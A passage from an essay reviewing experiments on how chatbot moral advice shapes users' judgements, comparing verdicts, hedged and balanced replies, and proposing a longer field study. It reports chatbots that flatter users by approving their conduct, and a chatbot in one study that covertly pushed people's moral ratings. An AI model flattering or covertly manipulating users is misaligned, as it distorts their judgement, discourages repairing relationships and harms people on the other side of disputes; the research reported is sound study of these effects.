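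People who read an approving reply rated themselves about 2 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about 1.5 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Tone had no significant effect on either rating. Judging by the margin of error for the verdict, the experiment could have missed a tone effect of about 0.3 points, but is unlikely to have missed one as large as the verdict's. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

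So a chatbot that tells Tom he is entitled to his concert will probably do similar harm whether its voice is chatty or neutral. But the experiment didn't vary hedging, and every reply gave a clear verdict.

The effects were smaller when 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. People whose chatbot approved of their behaviour rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those whose chatbot disapproved, and were 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of the answers about 9% higher and their likelihood of using the model again 13% higher. Training on such ratings would reward verdicts that please the user, whatever their register.

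Both chatbots in this experiment were extreme. The researchers told one to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "morally unacceptable", so part of the difference may come from people accepting blame they didn't deserve. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition because they found that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Balanced prose may therefore still influence the user's decision. Tom, who wants to go to the concert, could easily take "Many people value both spontaneity and reliability" as permission.

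The approving replies also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. That could be one reason those replies made people less willing to apologise, though the analysis was exploratory. A balanced answer should give the other person more attention, since even a dull numbered list would include the point that Tom's friend may not find a replacement.

### Distrust of AI advisers

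People who distrust AI moral advice might resist it. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four preregistered studies of 2,604 people by Simon Myers and Jim Everett. Participants trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, even when both gave the same advice. They trusted both less when the advice was utilitarian, meaning that it accepted harm to some people for the greater good or put a larger number of strangers ahead of those close to home. They expected AI to give more such advice. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with the AI in future more than they would with a human.

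But distrusting an AI doesn't seem to protect people from its influence once they have read its advice. In the remaining experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 801 people read identical replies labelled as written by a person or an AI. They trusted the AI less and rated its replies lower, but the label made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Most people ordinarily reject pushing the stranger in the bridge dilemma, a standard example of a utilitarian sacrifice, but 70% of those who read ChatGPT's reasoned case for pushing approved of doing so.

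Distrust may instead limit influence earlier, by keeping some people from asking an AI at all. When Park and colleagues asked about new tasks, participants declined to consult any of the three bots in 12% of choices, and refused to let any of them act on their behalf in 38%. Experiments in which everyone reads the advice include people who would never have asked for it, so they may overstate how much AI changes moral judgement across a population.

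A decisive model could put more people off if its verdicts are also utilitarian. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) gave the switch case 1,000 times each to GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early model built to reason before answering. GPT-4o said yes to the sacrifice 41.5% of the time, and in 26.1% of its answers it discussed the dilemma's complexity instead of saying yes or no. o1-mini said yes 99.2% of the time and avoided a yes or no 0.7% of the time. Both models are old, and the prompt also asked how many people would die, which may have encouraged the models to count lives. Still, developers who want users to trust a model's moral advice have a reason to keep some of the balanced manner, whether or not it helps users think.

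### Room to think or an end to the inquiry

The case for balanced prose is that it leaves the decision with the user. Krügel and colleagues recommended in 2023 that chatbots decline to take a moral stance and ideally give arguments on both sides with a caveat. Liew and colleagues similarly describe an ideal artificial adviser that uses Socratic dialogue to help people question their assumptions instead of giving a verdict. If a recommendation without reasons can change people's verdicts, leaving it out should let them reach their own. Kim and colleagues' results add some support, since hedges made people more likely to look elsewhere.

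A balanced answer isn't necessarily neutral, however, because it includes some considerations and leaves out others. Russo and colleagues found that models concentrate on far fewer values than human commenters do. Tom may assume that three numbered points cover everything that matters and stop looking for a fourth. He may also miss a verdict that the answer expresses only through its wording. Stanford University (2026) quotes a model's reply that sounds measured but excuses the user, calling their actions "unconventional" but attributing them to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

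An adviser that seems objective may have more of such influence. In the experiment with human and AI labels, approving replies had more effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. In the live chats, people described the flattering model as objective or fair about as often as others described the critical one that way. But the researchers measured perceived objectivity after people had read the reply, so some people may have called the adviser objective because they welcomed its verdict.

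Two experiments from 2026 show that the effects of talking with a chatbot can last for weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from moral rules or from consequences. Each version moved people's judgements towards its own kind of reasoning. Straight afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their attachment to rules and 0.98 in their attention to consequences. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. The follow-up used the same dilemmas, so some people may have remembered their earlier answers without adopting the principle behind them.

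In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral certain acts were and then discuss them with a chatbot that covertly pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, but Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this out. They also infer that participants didn't notice the manipulation, because participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that avoided moral topics. This is weak evidence, since people can notice a push without finding it convincing.

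The chatbots in both experiments had instructions to steer people in a particular direction. The results make it plausible that a narrow set of values could rub off on users, but they don't show that ordinary balanced prose has this effect. The two hypotheses predict different outcomes on each measure of deliberation:

| Measure | If balanced prose leaves room to think | If it ends the inquiry |
|---|---|---|
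| Options considered | Users add some that the answer left out | Users choose from those in the answer |
| Reasons weighed | They vary from person to person | They repeat the answer's list |
| Time spent | Users go on thinking or ask someone else | Users decide soon after reading |
| Change of verdict | It follows the user's own values | It moves towards the values the model favours |
| Confidence | It depends on how good the reasons are | It rises even when the reasons are poor |
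| Responsibility | Users can defend the decision themselves | Users point to the chatbot's fairness |

Responsibility will be the hardest of these to measure by asking people directly. Most of Krügel and colleagues' participants believed their judgement was their own, even though it depended on the advice. Researchers would do better to ask people to defend the decision against an objection the chatbot never raised.

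Both hypotheses could also be right, but about different users. A balanced answer may help an undecided user think and give an excuse to a user who is looking for one. More deliberation also doesn't always help. A woman whose husband monitors her phone may have thought about leaving for years, and may need to hear that she is free to go more than she needs another list of considerations.

### A longer field study

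Lyu and colleagues' design is a reasonable template because it measured people before the conversations, just after them, and again two weeks later without the chatbot. A field study would need to run for months and follow people's real decisions. Before asking for advice, participants would describe a decision and record their options, reasons, leaning and confidence.

Researchers would then randomly assign participants to one of four chatbots or to a group with no chatbot. The first chatbot would give a plain verdict, the second would give the same verdict with hedges, the third would set out both sides before giving that verdict, and the fourth would set out both sides without giving a verdict. Researchers could use Isley and colleagues' two-step method to keep the verdict the same across the first three. They should exclude cases of abuse, where withholding a verdict could do real harm.

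About 400 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two versions. The researchers should recruit more, since some would drop out. They would also need to record how often people chose to consult the chatbot, because it can't influence people for long if its manner puts them off.

The study should record what people did afterwards, since Isley and colleagues' experiment on softened advice measured only preferences and expectations. If participants agree, researchers could also ask the other person involved. Tom's friend, for example, knows whether he turned up on Saturday and, if he didn't, whether he told her the truth.

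The last step would be to give everyone a new dilemma without a chatbot and compare the reasons they list. If people who had spent months with the balanced versions gave a narrower and more uniform set of reasons than people who had used no chatbot, they would have absorbed the values in the balanced prose. If they gave more, and more varied, reasons, they would have learned from it to look at a problem from several sides.
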